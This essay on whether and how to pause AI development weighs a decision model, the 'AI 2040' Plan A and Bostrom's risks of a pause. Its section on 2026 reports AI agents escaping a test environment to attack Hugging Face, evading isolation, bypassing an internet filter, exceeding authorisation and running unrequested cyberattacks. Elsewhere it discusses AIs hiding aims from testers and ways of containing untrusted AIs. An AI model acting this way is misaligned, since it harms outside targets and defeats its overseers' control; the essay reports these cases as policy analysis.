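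Faster testing would not solve this, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, leaving its developers with no visible error to correct. Kokotajlo thinks a few months of safety research would probably not be enough, and that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the work. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues as it is.

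A ban that turns out to be unnecessary does irreversible harm to everyone who dies waiting for it to end. But governments can lift it and humanity can try again, which would be impossible after extinction.

In an AI Futures Project example that Gan borrows, AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated the risk of each company's work and the government capped that risk. Kokotajlo puts it at about 15% if governments adopt the plan his group recommends. All three figures are the judgements of people who were already very worried.

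### Which beliefs decide it?

A pause can make things worse if it collapses, because the race then resumes with more chips and less trust. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the race simply continues, s the risk if a pause runs its full course, f the risk if the pause collapses, and q the chance that it collapses. Pausing is safer if

(1 − q)s + qf < r,

which means that q must be below (r − s)/(f − s).

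| Risk if the race continues | Risk after a completed pause | Risk if the pause collapses | Highest acceptable chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 43% |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |

The top row uses the AI Futures Project's 75% and Kokotajlo's 15%, and the other figures are illustrative. Someone with Kokotajlo's fears should accept a treaty even if it will probably fail. Someone who puts the risk of racing at 10%, and expects a pause only to halve it, should accept a treaty only if it has at least an 80% chance of holding. In the bottom row, a ten-year pause is a mistake even if it is certain to hold, because by Ord's estimates the other existential risks would add about 0.9 percentage points of risk in that time.

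Two people can therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about a pause. One may think safety research will stall without better models to study, so that s is hardly lower than r. The other may expect good progress but doubt that China and the United States would keep their word.

### Building safely in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the interview, Kokotajlo used the attack as his example of a model evading control and described it as a search for "an answer key", but METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test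 was scored.

OpenAI then slowed its own development. For two weeks it paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. By the end of the month it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

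Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that the company had set up the tests wrongly. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That judgment may be correct, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result when it assesses its own model.

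Little public evidence suggests that safety is outpacing capability. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill at finishing an attack rather than a greater tendency to start one, but either would make the newer model more dangerous.

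Both sides can cite these events. Developers found real failures by building and testing real systems, and OpenAI stopped work without any law requiring it to. Bostrom describes this kind of pause as a frontrunner "burning lead" and finds it relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement. It ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which he also counts in its favor, but this means it can last only as long as the lead.

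Developers hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, but that research depends heavily on judging whether a plausible answer is right, which these agents did poorly.

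Politicians and executives responded mostly with promises. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The other two steps need agreement from people who had not given it, including Mark Zuckerberg, who implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

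On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the two governments had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. A treaty to halt AI would have to start with talks like these, but President Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

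### Could tests end a ban?

The MIRI draft treaty and the *Statement on Superintelligence* would both end the halt when experts agree that it is safe to continue. The experts would need evidence, most obviously from testing.

Bostrom's model shows how little a test may reveal. In it, a system's chance of failing a given test equals its risk of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk fails 10% of the time. He notes that such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at measuring moderate risks. If a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to carry a 1% risk or a 10% risk, the system would have to pass 31 tests in a row before the regulator could be 95% sure that the risk was 1%. Even this assumes that the tests are independent and that the AI does not behave better when it recognises one.

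Tests can therefore rule out a bad system more easily than they can certify a safe one. Before regulators could confidently end a ban, researchers would also have to understand how a system reaches its decisions, or prove something about what it will do. But if the ban kept everyone from building the system, regulators could examine only its weaker predecessors.

### A pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040

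The most detailed plan for ending a pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project introduced in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* that many ambitious proposals prove unworkable when someone thinks through how to carry them out, so his group wrote its own as a year-by-year story.

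In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In 2035 they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

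The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Because nobody assumes that the expert AIs are trustworthy, they are kept in data centres whose connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do, and people and AIs acting as traitors keep trying to defeat the security. Researchers use the limited work they can trust to make the AIs more honest, then use the more honest AIs to put tens of billions of researcher-years into the main problem. Ideally, they would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose good behaviour they could prove.

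Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, people would give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would still decide ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Because this would reduce the danger from other people, Alexander sees little need to hurry after that and would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the aligned AIs advised it.

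The weak point is knowing whether the work has succeeded. People could read only a small fraction of the research, so they would have to rely on AIs to check other AIs. Proofs would help because they can be much easier to check than to find, but they would cover only the properties that someone had managed to define. Kokotajlo himself thinks the problem is probably solvable with enough time, but he expects that people will not solve it before superintelligence arrives. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

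People alive today would lose far less under Plan A than under a ban that held AI at its current level. Plan A forecasts that the economy will roughly double every year at the height of the boom, and that AI will cure various diseases before superintelligence exists. In its scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone lives on a dividend paid for by AI. But the plan gives up the safety margin of an early halt, because people would have to live alongside billions of expert-level AIs for years while finding out whether they can trust them.

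A complete halt would keep that margin. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that the AI Futures Project calls this Plan S and objects mainly that the agreement could break down and that somebody could build AI in secret. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms keep improving. He thinks governments should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two, and points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's own pause may be too long by this standard, since cooperation in Gan's main example ends after 18.9 months. In an online discussion, one of Plan A's authors accepted that Plan S might even be better.

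### Smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a ban to wait for human researchers who are clever enough to build superintelligence correctly on the first attempt. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that today's scientists depend too much on trial and error. The researchers they have in mind would never wrongly predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget, or accept a false theory merely because everyone around them believed it.

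This gives governments something to measure, since they could ask the new researchers to forecast the results of difficult projects and then check how accurate the forecasts were. A good record would be encouraging, but it would come from projects where mistakes show up quickly, and a mistake about superintelligence might take longer to show up.

It would also take a long time. If the first enhanced children were born in 2035, few would be doing independent research before about 2060. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 78% chance of lasting those 25 years.

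Readers of *AI 2040* asked why its complete-halt scenario left out enhancing human intelligence. One author replied that he considered enhancement less important than other people did, because smarter people might simply race to superintelligence faster. A reader answered that most smarter people would want to stop such a race. The reader guessed that if everyone's intelligence fell by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, nobody would ever notice the danger of superintelligence. Raising everyone's intelligence by the same amount, the reader suggested, might reveal options that nobody can see now. The author thought such an increase would be a much bigger change than producing a few geniuses, but very unlikely even within 60 years.

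The reader's comparison is a good argument for greater intelligence in general, but a weaker one for a small group of brilliant researchers, because they would still have to persuade everyone else to wait for them.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then take as long as they needed to think about what kind of future would be best, while the rest of life went on. He calls this the long reflection. People would not need a complete answer, but they should be confident enough about the general direction before taking any irreversible step.

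This proposal requires a pause to achieve more than the others do. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its makers would pass a safety test, but Ord would still want to know whether people had any good idea what to ask it to do. No test could show that the reflection was complete. The closest thing to one would be whether people who began with very different values had come to agree that a particular step was worth taking, and their agreement would be evidence only if they had been free to argue about it.

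A ban on AI alone would not make the world safe enough for centuries of reflection. With the remaining risk at 8.7% a century, three centuries would carry a 24% chance of existential catastrophe. Plan A includes a much shorter period of reflection, in which people spend the pause debating which values to give AI and how far it should follow governments. A few years may be enough to rule out some terrible choices, but hardly enough for the reflection Ord has in mind.

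### Chips that pile up

Each of these endings assumes that the pause goes well. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is overhang, in which AI would jump ahead suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI first.

Tom Davidson applies this to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets the world keep building data centres. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

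The plan would make the new chips easy to destroy. The US and China would each hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres, or each would build its new data centres in a third country, where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. American data centres might go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

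The destruction would have to be almost complete to work. On Davidson's figures, destroying 90% of the chips in 2040 would still leave about 1,000 times as many as at the start, enough for an explosion in three days. Destroying 99% would leave 100 times as many, enough for an explosion in two weeks. Governments might also hesitate to use the switch, because by then AI would be doing most of the world's work.

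Regulators could instead limit chips and let algorithms improve slowly. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years, and *Additional research for Plan A* lists it as a variant worth working out. Plan A limits algorithms and lets the chip supply grow because ideas, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. If the legal supply grew 10,000-fold, a secret project's share of the world's computing power would fall from 1% to about a ten-thousandth of 1%, though its chips would work as well as before. Scher and colleagues would restrict both chips and algorithms, which would mean giving up Plan A's boom.

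### Secret and military projects

Bostrom warns that a pause could drive AI research underground or into less cooperative countries. If the pause exempted national security, work would move from companies to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A government with exclusive access to advanced AI could also use it to seize power. These are strong objections to a national moratorium with a military exemption. Bostrom accepts that an international ban with good inspections might avoid these problems.

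The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, it could probably keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them later. That is more than 90,000 times the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Alexander reports that a covert project using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, such a project could undermine a fifty-year ban but probably not a five-year pause.

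Plan A would also require companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and hidden biases. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to make sharing such ideas a crime. Secrecy would protect the world from amateurs, but not from the US and China, the two countries most able to cheat. Another participant pointed out that officials in both countries would still know the algorithm, and either government could run it without the other finding out.

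### Pauses that never end

If inspections are strict enough to prevent secret projects, a short halt might become a permanent ban, which is another danger on Bostrom's list. If every country is in the agreement, nobody can restart development without permission. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium similarly led to the revival of a permanent phase-out.

Bostrom compares deciding to restart with getting into cold water. A swimmer may be determined to go in and still put it off at the last moment, and officials could do the same with every new launch date. Whoever is in charge at the time may also be healthy enough to wait a few more decades. He expects rivalry to prevent endless delay usually, but not if one dominant country or international body controls the timing.

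The rule for ending a pause could matter as much as anyone's intentions. Suppose that in any year each of two governments has an independent 20% chance of wanting to restart. If both must agree, the pause lasts 25 years on average. If either can end it, the average is less than three. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan contains "only half of a deal" because it describes in detail how to monitor computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, so someone would have to decide whether alignment had been solved.

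Governments could set an expiry date for the pause and require a vote to extend it. This would guard against endless delay, but if a political dispute blocked the vote, the pause would lapse and an AI that everyone knew to be unsafe might be released. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger should prefer a pause that continues by default, with a public debate at fixed intervals about whether to end it.

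Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. But advocates may need a mass movement to get any moratorium at all.

### When the campaign does the damage

Some of the harms Bostrom lists could come from campaigning for a pause, even if no government adopts one. Rival countries may hear talk of AI's dangers and conclude that the technology is strategically vital. A few campaigners might turn to violence, and companies might unite against criticism and sideline safety researchers. If the warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore later ones. Most of these effects could follow from any prominent warning about AI, so the only sure way to avoid them would be to say nothing. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign could do some good,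 such as making governments more willing to fund safety research.

Other problems depend on how the halt is designed. Badly written rules could add paperwork and slow down useful products without making anything safer. A halt could cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over existing wealth. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they need it. Plan A reduces this last risk by tying the halt to what AI can do, provided governments can recognise the chosen capability level before a company passes it.
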